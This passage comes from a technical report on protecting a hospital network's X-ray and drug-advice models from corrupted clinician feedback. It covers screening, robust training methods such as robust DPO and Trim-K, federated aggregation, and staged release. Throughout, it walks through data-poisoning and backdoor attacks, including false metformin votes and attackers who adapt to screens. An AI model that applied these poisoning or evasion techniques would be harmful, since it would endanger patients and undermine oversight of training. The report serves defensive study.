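The method also found errors nobody had planted. When people checked the 100 original labels with the worst influence scores, they judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 unclear. Among 100 labels chosen at random, they judged 13 wrong.

As few as 50 reference pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With reference pairs from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. Finding false votes about metformin would therefore require reference pairs about metformin. Min and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the screen.

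Influence estimates also can't distinguish a lie from an honest minority opinion. Suppose the 8 honest votes for restarting metformin and the ward doctor's 25 false ones all compare the same two answers. Their gradients are identical, so all 33 votes get the same influence score.

### Comparing differently built models

Abtahi and colleagues propose detecting poisoned data by comparing models instead of ratings. Their framework, MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), runs several differently built models on the same case and shows clinicians the minority answers along with the consensus. Poisoning one model's data should affect only that model, so its answers would begin to differ from the others'.

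For a model that reads X-rays, they suggest comparing the current version with the two before it and with other vendors' models. For an assistant trained on clinicians' feedback, they suggest using both general models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and medical ones. If the other vendors' models agree with one another but differ from the hospital's, that may indicate poisoning. If all the current models agree but differ from older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

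Disagreements are too common to investigate one by one. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases even on expert panels, which would be 600 to 1,000 of the network's 20,000 films. MEDLEY would therefore record the normal rate of disagreement first and then look for departures from it, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients or one type of decision.

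Abtahi and colleagues mark all of these configurations as "unvalidated". They have not assessed the computing costs, and they list the number of alerts, the false-alarm rate and the burden on clinicians as open questions. Screening could also miss an attack, because models built differently but trained on the same ratings could all learn the same errors, and an attacker who adds a few false ratings each quarter would gradually shift the older versions too. Even a correct alarm shows only which patients' cases are affected, so staff must still search for the ratings responsible.

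### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 50 of the drug-advice assistant's 10,000 ratings are malicious, and a screen catches 90% of malicious ratings while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. It flags 45 malicious ratings and about 498 of the 9,950 honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The percentage depends heavily on how common malicious ratings are:

| Malicious ratings in 10,000 | Malicious ratings flagged | Honest ratings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
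|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |

With 50 malicious ratings, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 543 flags needs about 45 hours a quarter and finds one malicious rating in every twelve flags. After a long run of honest ratings, she may start approving flagged ratings without reading them. The network could first review flags on the 400 or so pairs where a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient. If flags are spread evenly, only about 22 will be on those pairs.

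Automatically deleting every flagged rating would cut the malicious share of the data from 0.5% to 0.05%, but it would also remove 498 honest ratings. Losing them would hardly matter if they were a random sample, but a screen tends to flag unusual ratings, which may hold information found nowhere else in the data. The five malicious ratings that remain could still determine the model's answer about a rarely used drug.

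The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half the flags to be correct. Requiring two screens, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, to agree would leave about 40 true flags and 25 false ones if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a specialist's unusual but correct opinion could trigger both screens.

A screening method can catch every poisoned example and still flag many clean ones. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) flags training examples whose gradients spread over many directions instead of a few. With 10% of the examples poisoned, it caught all of the poisoned ones in every test. On one of the four question-answering datasets, though, its reported scores imply that 42% to 46% of the flagged examples were clean. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same when only 0.5% of the data was poisoned, only 5% or 6% of the flagged examples would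 be poisoned.

Screens are more useful against ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than attacks. In the influence study, nearly half of the worst-scoring labels were wrong, partly because about 13% of all labels were wrong. A hospital that screens for sabotage may mostly find misread questions and wrong clicks, which are also worth correcting.

### Attackers who prepare for the screen

Poisoned data can carry labels that people gave honestly. *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators trained with RLHF. The attacker supplied altered images for comparison but did not control the people comparing them. Each altered image looked almost the same to a person as a harmless one, so the recorded preference looked correct. The reward model, however, detected features that the person couldn't see.

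In one test, researchers tried to make an image generator add glasses whenever a prompt described someone as old. A clean generator did so in about 11% of images. After the researchers poisoned 3% of the training data with such images, the rate rose to between 73% and 83%. Checking raters against hidden reference cases wouldn't help, because the raters had done nothing wrong.

Duan and colleagues measured only how similar the images looked. They suggested several countermeasures, such as comparing the reward model's scores with those of other models, but did not run the poisoned data through any detector. Their results show that a person inspecting the labels could miss the attack, but not that every screening method would. In the hospital network, a similar attack would require altering the X-ray images, which the partner hospital could do more easily than a ward doctor.

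Two recent methods did better against attackers who knew about them, but both scan the finished model instead of the ratings. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested an attacker who tries to use just enough poison to succeed unnoticed. The attacker poisoned between 0.2% and 5% of 80,000 training examples for a model that writes code. The scan became more successful as the attack did, so none of the amounts tested produced a strong attack that evaded detection.

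*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original model. Its audit finds the three of 141 tasks on which the two models' word predictions differ most. It then looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of those tasks but in none of the original model's. In 12 models poisoned by an attacker who knew the audit, every attack became weaker. Two still succeeded, and the audit detected both, one only narrowly.

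The attackers therefore lost much of their effect by evading these scans, whereas the vote-riggers lost little by evading the account screen. The scans would be less useful for the drug-advice assistant. If false votes changed its advice from "recheck the kidneys" to "restart tonight", the original model would probably have used both phrases already, so the audit would flag nothing new.

### Honest ratings that look suspicious

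Filtering can change whose judgement the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data. This reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers aren't real preferences, so the new majority may be the better guide. Even so, the change is too large to treat the filter as routine data cleaning. The raters were not judging medical answers.

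Suppose the network's transplant centre supplies 100 ratings a quarter. Its patients take unusual drug combinations, and its doctors disagree with the trusted outside model on 40% of the pairs, compared with 5% for other departments. Deleting every disagreement removes 40 of the centre's ratings and leaves 60 that match the outside model. The assistant then learns nothing from the centre that it couldn't have learned from the outside model.

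Rare patients cause a similar problem for loss filters. The X-ray model may have been trained on only a few films of people with one lung removed, so it predicts their labels badly even when the radiologist labeled them correctly. If the filter discards those films, the model stays bad at reading them and the filter discards them again next quarter. Holzinger wanted doctors in the loop for their knowledge of rare diseases, which a careless filter would remove.

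### Quarantine, review, then decide

A flag should start a review instead of a deletion. For the hospital network, the review could work like this:

1. The software quarantines the rating. It keeps the original record and the reason for the flag, but leaves the rating out of the next update.
2. Staff group related flags. Twenty-five votes on metformin from one doctor become a single case, which makes a pattern easier to see and saves time.
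3. A clinician who knows the subject but has no stake in the outcome judges the case independently. She sees the question and both answers, or the original film, without the recorded judgement, the rater's name or the reason for the flag. Some unflagged cases go into the same pile so that she can't assume something is wrong.
4. If her answer matches the recorded one, the rating returns to the training data, unless the grouped flags suggest tampering. If it differs, staff ask the original rater for a reason, because he may know something about the patient that the record omits.
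5. If the reason doesn't settle the matter, the case goes to adjudication. Staff correct the rating, restore it or leave it out, and record why.

One wrong rating doesn't show bad intent, so any accusation should rest on a pattern across many cases. The network should also track how many of each department's ratings are in quarantine and how long they have been there. A rating held there for a year affects the model no more than a deleted one, so a small transplant centre could lose much of its influence without anyone intending it.

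The network can find out how much a screen misses by flipping 100 stored votes, including some on metformin, in a copy of the data and counting how many the screen flags. Checking a random sample of unflagged ratings would reveal much less, because if five malicious ratings were left among about 9,450, a sample of 200 would probably contain none.

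## Training methods that limit the damage of bad feedback

Some false ratings will get past any screen and into the training data. Developers can limit the harm by changing how the model learns from ratings, without knowing which ones are false. These methods all assume something about the corruption, for example that ratings flip at random or that an attacker can change at most K of them. When the assumption is wrong, some of these methods produce a worse model than ordinary training would.

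### Random flips at a known rate

The simplest assumption is that every vote has the same chance, ε, of flipping, whatever the question and whoever the voter. Careless clicks come close to this. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan used the assumption in 2024 to design a method called robust DPO. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, restate its formula, which replaces the ordinary DPO loss L on each preference pair with

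corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(stated order) − ε × L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε).

The stated order is the preference as the database holds it, and the reversed order swaps the two answers.

Suppose the drug-advice assistant scores answer A above answer B by 1, and doctors really do prefer A. A vote for A has a loss of 0.313 and a vote for B a loss of 1.313. If 20% of the votes for A flip at random, the average loss rises from 0.313 to 0.513, so training penalises the assistant for a correct ranking. With ε set to 0.2, the corrected losses are

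- for an unflipped vote: (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020
- for a flipped vote: (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647.

Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is the loss the assistant would have had on clean votes. The negative number has no meaning by itself, because only the average matters.

The correction also reverses the shrinkage that averaging leaves behind, which made a true 80% preference look like 74% when one vote in ten flipped. If nothing else influences the answer, the corrected loss is lowest when the model's preference is

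(recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.80.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 preference pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, 30% of them flipped. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two models choose identically, to measure how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained on clean data. With random flips, the divergence was 0.041 for ordinary DPO and 0.010 for robust DPO, the lowest of any method they tried. They had given robust DPO the true flip rate, which a hospital would have to estimate, perhaps by showing doctors some pairs twice. If the network assumed 20% when the real rate was 10%, the formula would turn the recorded 74% into 90%, making the assistant too confident.

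As ε approaches 0.5, the method becomes very sensitive to which votes happen to be flipped. In the example, the corrected losses of an unflipped and a flipped vote differ by 1.67 at ε = 0.2, 5 at ε = 0.4 and 50 at ε = 0.49. The network would need more than 13 times as many votes at ε = 0.4 as at ε = 0.2 to average out this noise equally well. At ε = 0.5, votes are no better than guesses and the formula divides by zero.

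A different problem arises when all the votes on a question agree. With ten votes out of ten for A and ε at 0.2, the formula gives a preference of 133%. No model can reach that figure, so training on these votes alone would widen the gap between the answers until something else stopped it. This could matter for the network, because many of its questions have only one vote. Conservative DPO is more cautious. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that it subtracts ε from each pair's weight in training, whereas robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.2, training on a unanimous vote stops widening the gap once the model is 80% sure. But conservative DPO doesn't recover the true preference, and with ε at 0.1 it would turn the recorded 74% into 69%.

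Robust DPO can strengthen an attack when someone chooses which votes to flip. In the metformin example, 16 flips left 16 votes for checking the kidneys and 24 for restarting the drug. Correcting for the true flip rate across the whole dataset, 0.16%, has almost no effect on this false majority. If the network assumed a 20% flip rate to allow for careless clicks, the fitted support for restarting would rise from 60% to 67%, because the formula treats many of the minority votes as mistakes.

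The same thing happened on a larger scale in tests by Yang and colleagues. When they chose the flips to push the model towards a particular target, ordinary DPO ended up 0.289 away from the clean model, and robust DPO ended up 1.079 away.

### Errors that depend on the case

Doctors' mistakes are unlikely to be equally common on every question. A tired doctor may confuse two long, similar answers but would probably notice a fatal dose. Xu and colleagues therefore give each pair its own flip probability. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO or FA-DPO, appeared in December 2025. It models the probability of a recorded preference as

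(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p),

where p is the language model's probability for the stated order and ε is now the estimated chance that this particular vote flipped. The loss is minus the logarithm of the result. Suppose a vote contradicts the model, which gives the stated order a probability of only 20%. The vote's weight then depends on ε:

| Estimated chance of a flip | Weight in training |
|---|---|
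| 0% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.17 |

A negative weight means that the model learns the opposite of the recorded vote.

Xu and colleagues estimate the flip probabilities with logistic regression on the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and how far apart the model scores them. None of these features depends on which answer the person picked. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the method fits the flip estimates using what the language model has learned early in training. It then alternates between updating the language model and updating the flip estimates.

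The theoretical guarantee requires accurate flip estimates, which can't always be worked out from votes alone. If 60% of recorded votes favour A, doctors may really be split 60 to 40, or they may prefer A by 90 to 10, with 37.5% of the votes flipped. The formula gives the same result for both, so the method has to rely on patterns across many questions to tell them apart. If transplant specialists often disagree with the assistant about long, technical answers, the method might wrongly assign their votes a flip probability above 50% and train the assistant on the opposite of what they said. Capping the network's estimate at 50% would prevent this, because the method could then ignore a vote but never reverse it.

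R³M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, relies on badly wrong votes being rare. It estimates a correction for each vote while training a reward model. A penalty proportional to each correction's size keeps most corrections at exactly zero. Training alternates between updating the reward model and updating the corrections, and takes hardly any more computation than standard RLHF.

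In effect, a penalty of this kind caps the weight of any vote that contradicts the model. With a cap of 0.5, the fitted preference from the 8-to-2 panel of doctors would be 87.5% instead of 80%, because the two dissenters would count for less. This helps if they misclicked but hurts if they knew something about the patients. After the metformin attack, the honest doctors are the dissenters, so the cap would raise support for the false answer from 60% to 67%, as robust DPO did.

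Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, fine-tune robots' control programs without assuming any particular distribution of errors in the feedback. They use each preference to rule out every setting of the program that would rank the pair the other way. One false preference can rule out the right setting, so their method does this conservatively. They report strong performance on simulated or physical handling tasks with 30% of the labels corrupted, but a robot's movements are very different from medical advice.

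### Why a flip has a fixed effect in a simple model

Other methods are designed to withstand an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the comparisons by flipping people's preferences or altering the features of what they compared. They aim for algorithms that provably find a nearly optimal policy, or way of behaving, from such data.

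Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can flip at most K stored votes under DPO. Their defence uses a property of log-linear models, the simple models with fixed features that the theoretical work on attacks also assumed. Let v be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let p be the model's current probability for the stated order. The gradient of the DPO loss on that pair is

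−β(1 − p)v.

Flipping the vote turns v into −v and p into 1 − p, so the gradient becomes

−β × p × (−v) = βpv.

The difference between the two is

βpv + β(1 − p)v = βv.

Because p cancels out, a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. The weights of an honest and a flipped vote add up to 1. They were 0.2 and 0.8 in the 8-to-2 example, and both would be 0.5 if the model had no preference yet.

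The network could therefore calculate before training how much damage flipping each vote could do. Yang and colleagues call the length of βv the flip-impact score. It is large when the two answers have very different features, and it is the same whichever answer the database lists as preferred, so an attacker can't lower a pair's score by flipping its label.

### Removing the most influential pairs

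Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest flip-impact scores and trains on the rest. No remaining flip can then have more impact than the highest-scoring pair still in the data. The method doesn't identify false votes, and many of the pairs it removes may have been labeled honestly.

Yang and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. One comes from the honest information that trimming throws away, and the other from flips among the pairs that remain. If N is the number of pairs, S is the sum of the K removed scores and s is the highest remaining score, then

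- error from lost honest data ≤ (K × s + S) / N
- error from surviving flips ≤ K × s / (N − K).

These limits apply to the average gradient, and they hold for any fixed set of up to K flips, even if the attacker knows about the trimming.

Suppose the network has 10,000 pairs and sets K to 100. The removed pairs have an average score of 1.8, and the highest remaining score is 1.2. The lost data can then contribute an error of up to 0.030 and the surviving flips up to 0.012, for a total of 0.042. Without trimming, 100 flips could shift the average gradient by at most S/N, or 0.018. Since S/N is always part of the formula for lost data, these general limits never prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. The actual error from losing honest data can be much smaller than its limit, because honest votes about different questions partly cancel out, so experiments have to show whether trimming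 helps.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight. The pair with rank r, counting from the highest score, gets a weight of

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ),

where τ controls how gradually the weights rise. In the main experiment K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The highest-scoring pair had a weight of about 0.09, the pair halfway down the list about 0.30, and the last of the 48,000 almost 1.

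Either method can include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A small error in the gradient can move the model a long way if the training loss is nearly flat around its minimum. The penalty adds curvature to the loss, which limits this drift, but the model also learns less from the honest votes.

### When trimming helped

The main experiment used three kinds of attack, each flipping 30% of the pairs. The first chose pairs at random, the second chose those with the highest flip-impact scores, and the third used the same team's earlier method for finding flips that push the model towards a target. That target was about as far from the model's starting point as clean training would have moved it, but in the opposite direction. The table gives each method's distance from the clean model.

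| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with the penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with the penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

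Trim-K did best against the highest-impact flips because it removed exactly the pairs the attacker had changed. It did worse than ordinary DPO against the targeted attack. Only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs scored high enough to be removed, so Trim-K also discarded 27,768 honest pairs. The share of flipped pairs fell only from 30% to about 25%.

Against the targeted attack, the penalty alone cut the distance to the clean model from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.118. Two methods designed for training data that don't match a model's later users did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107. However, both remained about 0.09 or more from the clean model even when nobody had flipped any feedback.

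A smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean better answers, because the clean model can be wrong too. An average distance also doesn't show whether an attack on one drug succeeded. Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. In smaller tests on three public datasets, they flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the votes. At 5%, every version with the penalty ended up farther from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. For the drug-advice assistant, 5% would be 500 pairs a quarter, over three times the ward doctor's budget of 156. At that level of corruption, a permanent penalty might do more harm by limiting learning than it prevents.

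### Setting K too high or too low

The guarantee requires K to be at least the number of flips, but setting K far too high moves the trained model away from the clean model when feedback is clean. When Yang and colleagues trained on unaltered votes but trimmed as if 48,000 might be false, Trim-K ended up 0.018 from the clean model and Soft-Trim-K 0.007, compared with zero for ordinary DPO.

They also kept a targeted attack at 20% of the votes while varying the assumed K from 0% to 32%. On HH-RLHF, the conversation dataset, Trim-K's distance from the clean model rose from 0.082 to 0.110 as K increased, measured this time on two answers per question. With the penalty, it stayed close to 0.063 throughout. The K that brought the model closest to the clean one was at least as large as the true number of flips in only 15 of 36 cases. A hospital couldn't choose K this way because it has no clean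 model for comparison.

The network can use the threat table as a starting point for choosing K, but no single K suits every attacker. Setting K to 156 would trim 1.6% of the assistant's pairs and cover the ward doctor's whole budget. The vendor could change all 10,000 votes, and trimming that many would leave nothing to train on, so controls on who can edit the database are a better defence against the vendor.

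The pairs Trim-K removes may also be especially useful. If one answer recommends a drug and the other warns that it could kill the patient, their features may be very different, and an honest vote on that pair teaches the model a lot. The network could exempt pairs that a pharmacist has confirmed, but the published guarantee doesn't cover that change.

### What happens in a neural network

The proofs apply only to log-linear models. In a neural network, the features that represent an answer change as the network learns, so a flip's effect changes too. A pair that looks harmless before training may become influential later. The loss can also have many low points, so a small error in the gradient may lead training to a different one.

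Yang and colleagues tried a small nonlinear model with a hidden layer of eight units, trained on 6,000 pairs with 30% targeted flips. Trim-K with the penalty had a distance of 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. Recalculating the flip-impact scores every 500 steps reduced Trim-K's distance from 0.115 to 0.106. Without the penalty, trimming was again worse than ordinary DPO.

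The text encoder that supplied the features in this experiment stayed fixed. But a language model with billions of parameters changes how it represents answers internally during training, and scoring every pair would take much more computation. The network could instead train a small log-linear reward model on fixed features and use it to check the assistant's answers. That would fit the theory better, but a simple model might miss important differences between medical answers.

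### Feedback that arrives while the model is learning

The methods described so far train on a finished dataset. In online learning, the model receives feedback as it trains, and each vote affects which answers it tries next. A false vote can therefore stop the model from trying a good answer again, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who intercepts people's comparisons. People compare each new behaviour with a fixed reference, and the model estimates the behaviour's value from the average reply. The attacker leaves the replies about one target behaviour unchanged and alters the rest so that every alternative appears to have no value. As a result, the model learns the target behaviour.

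Their defence assumes that the attacker can change at most C of the m replies about each behaviour. It raises the average reply, a, to

a + γ(1 − a), where γ = C / (C + m).

Suppose 20 doctors compare a new drug answer with the reference answer and 16 prefer the new one, for an average of 0.80. An attacker reverses five of the 16 favorable replies, which lowers the average to 0.55. With C at 5, γ is 0.2 and the adjusted average is 0.64. The adjustment raises low averages the most, so the model is more likely to explore answers that look bad.

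This adjustment can't restore the right order by itself. If another answer averages 0.70 from honest replies, the formula raises it to 0.76, which is still above the better answer's 0.64. The guarantee depends on asking so many times that C false replies hardly affect the average.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence in a simulation where an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid. Under attack, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as the undefended method without an attack. But their formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each combination of position and action, of which the attacker could change about 5 million, or one in 1.6 million. They don't report how the undefended method performs against an attacker with the same small budget. The result supports the theory but gives no reason to think that a hospital could use the defence with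 20 doctors.

Exploration is also difficult because an assistant shouldn't give doctors who are treating patients advice that looks bad just to find out whether it is good. The network could have pharmacists compare such answers offline, but their time would limit the number of comparisons.

### When rare disasters matter most

A system that gives good advice on average can still be dangerous if its worst answers are bad enough. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. If α is 0.2, CVaR averages only the worst fifth.

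False feedback about the worst cases has a larger effect on CVaR than on the overall average. Suppose corrupted votes make the results of 4 patients in a group of 100 look 10 points better than they were, and these 4 remain among the worst 20. The average over all patients rises by 0.4 points, but the CVaR, here the average over the worst 20, rises by 2. A system that focuses on patient safety can therefore be more sensitive to some false feedback than one that maximises average quality.

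Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, published a defence in September 2026 that asks for only one comparison per round. It allows the attacker at most C flips over the whole run. Before seeing a vote, the method calculates how uncertain it is about that kind of comparison, u, and gives the vote a weight of

1 if u is no larger than a chosen limit χ, and χ/u otherwise.

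An attacker would do the most damage by flipping votes on unfamiliar questions, where little other evidence contradicts the flipped votes. The rule limits any one vote's influence to χ, so C flipped votes have a combined influence of at most χC. The method widens its margin of error by that amount and picks the policy with the best CVaR that the margin allows.

Ni and Lai measure success by regret, the total shortfall compared with always using the best policy. When the method knows how actions lead to outcomes, its regret over T rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to

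(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features and κ reflects how strongly people's votes respond to differences in quality. The second part is the cost of the attack. Going from the average over all cases (α = 1) to the worst fifth multiplies that part by 5 and the first by only about 2.2.

The method was tested in a small simulation with nine choices, four possible outcomes and four kinds of attack. With 20 flips in 6,000 rounds, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack. A version that also allowed for corruption but gave every vote full weight had a regret of about 5,400 to 5,500. A method that ignored corruption could have lower regret than the robust one because it did less unnecessary exploration. But its margin of error was no longer reliable, and with 80 flips the true values fell outside it in every trial.

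In a hospital, the rule most heavily discounts votes about rare diseases and unusual drug combinations, even though those votes may come from the only specialist who knows the answer. Repeated votes on similar cases would reduce the uncertainty and restore their weight, but a rare disease may not provide enough cases.

### Combining updates from several hospitals

In federated learning, an attacker inside one hospital can bypass limits on individual votes by writing the parameter changes directly. The coordinator who combines the hospitals' changes can use robust aggregation, which replaces the ordinary average with a rule less affected by extreme values.

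Suppose five hospitals send updates for one parameter of the X-ray reader: 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and −2.0. The mean is −0.316, so the last hospital reverses the direction of the change. The median is 0.10, and so is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. For a whole model, the coordinator can apply either rule to each parameter separately.

The median protects well here because the honest hospitals nearly agree. If the fifth hospital sent a huge positive number instead, the median would be 0.11, so an attacker could move it by only 0.01. If the honest hospitals disagreed more, with updates of −0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the fifth could put the median anywhere between 0 and 0.1 by sending a number that looks as ordinary as the others. That range is ten times as wide, and small shifts in the same direction every quarter could add up.

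Taking the median of hospitals' updates can shut out an attacker, but it can also shut out honest hospitals whose patients are different. A children's hospital sees different chests from a general hospital, and a transplant centre sees infections that are rare elsewhere. If three hospitals send updates near 0.10 and two specialist centres send −0.40, the median stays near 0.10 and the shared model learns nothing from the specialists about that parameter. An ordinary average would be −0.10, which might suit neither group.

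One remedy is to share only part of the model. The hospitals could jointly train the layers that detect edges and shapes, while each trains its own final layers on its own patients. This would let specialist centres keep what they have learned, but a small hospital would have fewer films for training its final layers. The coordinator could also compare each hospital's updates with its earlier ones, although a new scanner can change a hospital's updates as abruptly as an attack.

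The hospital network has a more basic problem, because it trains the X-ray reader with only one partner. The median of two numbers is their mean, so using the median offers no protection. The network needs at least three independent participants, and more than half of them must be honest. Splitting its own hospitals into separate participants would raise the number, but it wouldn't help if one attacker controlled the systems they share. Some federated systems protect patients' privacy with encryption that reveals only the sum of all updates. A coordinator can't calculate a median from a sum, so the hospitals would have to give up some of that privacy or use more complicated encryption.

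### Choosing a method

No one appears to have published a test of these methods on clinicians' feedback. The trimming experiments used public preference data, including comparisons derived from Reddit, and both online defences were tested only in small simulations. The network would have to treat any of these methods as experimental. The table shows which situation each method suits.

| Likely corruption | Method | What the network must know or provide | Main danger |
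|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clicks at a similar rate on every question | Robust DPO | The flip rate, well below 50% | Strengthens a false majority |
| More mistakes on some kinds of question | FA-DPO | Features that predict mistakes | Can train on the opposite of an honest vote |
| A few badly wrong votes from any cause | R³M | How heavily to penalise corrections | Discounts an honest minority |
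| At most K stored votes flipped by an attacker | Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K, usually with a penalty for leaving the starting model | An upper limit on K | Loses informative pairs, and the proofs don't cover large neural networks |
| A few false replies among many about the same answer | The online defence by Yang and colleagues | A limit for each answer and a vast number of replies | Needs far more replies than doctors can give |
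| A limited number of flips during online learning, where the worst outcomes matter most | The weighting method by Ni and Lai | An upper limit on all flips | Discounts votes on rare cases |
| False updates from a minority of hospitals | Median or trimmed mean | At least three independent hospitals and access to each one's update | Ignores honest hospitals with unusual patients |

For the X-ray reader, ordinary reading errors are the most common problem, so a correction for random flips is a reasonable place to start. The network should estimate separate error rates for films with and without pneumonia and use a version of the correction that takes both, because radiologists may miss the disease more often than they report it when it is absent. For the drug-advice assistant, the network could try a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model, which needs no estimate of K. Neither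 change would correct the metformin answer once false votes outnumber honest ones, unless the starting model already favoured checking the kidneys or the network added trusted answers from its pharmacists.

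## Testing, recording and reversing updates

Neither screening nor robust training removes every false rating, so the hospital network should assume that any quarterly update could be bad. It can test each new model before clinicians rely on it, record the model's training data, and keep earlier versions. American and European rules for medical AI address some of these measures.

### Six steps from feedback to release

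The network could handle each update like this:

1. Freeze the current model. Staff save its parameters, its software and settings, and a list of the feedback it learned from.
2. Train a candidate on the feedback that passed screening, while the current model stays in use.
3. Test both models on the same protected reference cases, and compare the results for each group of patients.
4. Run the candidate silently. It processes live cases beside the current model, but clinicians see only the current model's output.
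5. Release the candidate in stages, beginning with one hospital or a small share of patients.
6. Keep the frozen model ready to run, and decide in advance what would make the network return to it.

A reference case is protected if nobody who supplies feedback can change its answer and no model ever trains on it. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the system stores radiologists' answers to the hidden reference films like any other feedback, those films enter the training set, and later models score well on them because they were trained on the same films. The network therefore needs one set of films for checking radiologists and another for testing models.

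A test also loses value each time developers use it. If a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, developers who test up to ten bad candidates and release the first that passes have about a 40% chance of releasing a bad model. The network should record every attempt, including failures, and save some fresh cases for a final test.

### What an overall score misses

Suppose the overworked radiologist has been dismissing alerts on lungs scarred by old tuberculosis, because they produce many borderline shadows. The updated X-ray reader now misses more pneumonia in these patients, who make up 1% of pneumonia cases. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60% in this group and is still 90% in everyone else. Overall sensitivity is now

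0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 60% = 89.7%.

The network tests the candidate on 2,000 films that show pneumonia. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the result, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points.

The fall of 0.3 points is less than half of that, so nobody could distinguish it from chance. A separate test on 200 films from patients with scarred lungs gives a very different result.

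| Test set | Films | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Standard error before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pneumonia cases | 2,000 | 90% | 89.7% | 0.67 points |
| Scarred lungs only | 200 | 90% | 60% | 2.1 points |

The result after the fall has a standard error of 3.5 points. Even if the two models had been tested on different sets of 200 films, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and the fall is more than seven times that. An overall test would need about 40,000 pneumonia films for a fall of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error.

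Running both models on the same films makes the overall test more sensitive, because the network can count the films on which their answers differ. About 20 of the 2,000 films show scarred lungs, so the candidate should miss about six pneumonias that the current model catches. If retraining had changed nothing else, six changes for the worse and none for the better would look suspicious, since chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 64. But retraining usually changes many answers. If it also changed 100 others, half for the better, the network would see 56 new misses and 50 new catches, a difference that chance could easily produce. The same cancelling-out hid wrong labels from the accuracy scores of reward models.

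If a tenth of the network's 20,000 films a quarter show pneumonia, the fault would cause about six extra missed cases a quarter. Only 20 films a quarter would show pneumonia in scarred lungs, so the network would need two and a half years to collect 200 for testing. It could save time by searching old records or asking other hospitals for films.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely: with 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The network could limit the chance to one in 400 per group, which would bring the total back to about 5%. With 200 films per group, the stricter limit would flag falls of roughly 8 points or more. It would detect the 30-point fall almost every time but miss most falls of 5 points.

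Choosing the groups is harder. The network can start with the cases in its threat table, such as metformin questions and referrals to the kidney clinic, and add groups by hospital, age and type of scanner. It can't test every combination, because eight yes-or-no features define 256 groups, and testing each with 200 films would take 51,200 films. Backdoors are even harder to test for, because the reference cases may not include the attacker's trigger. For the drug-advice assistant, the network can at least include reference cases for every drug that could seriously harm a patient, since a drug's name is an obvious trigger.

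### Silent running and staged release

Reference cases predate the test, so they may not include images from a scanner installed last month. A silent run tests the candidate model on current images without affecting care or feedback.

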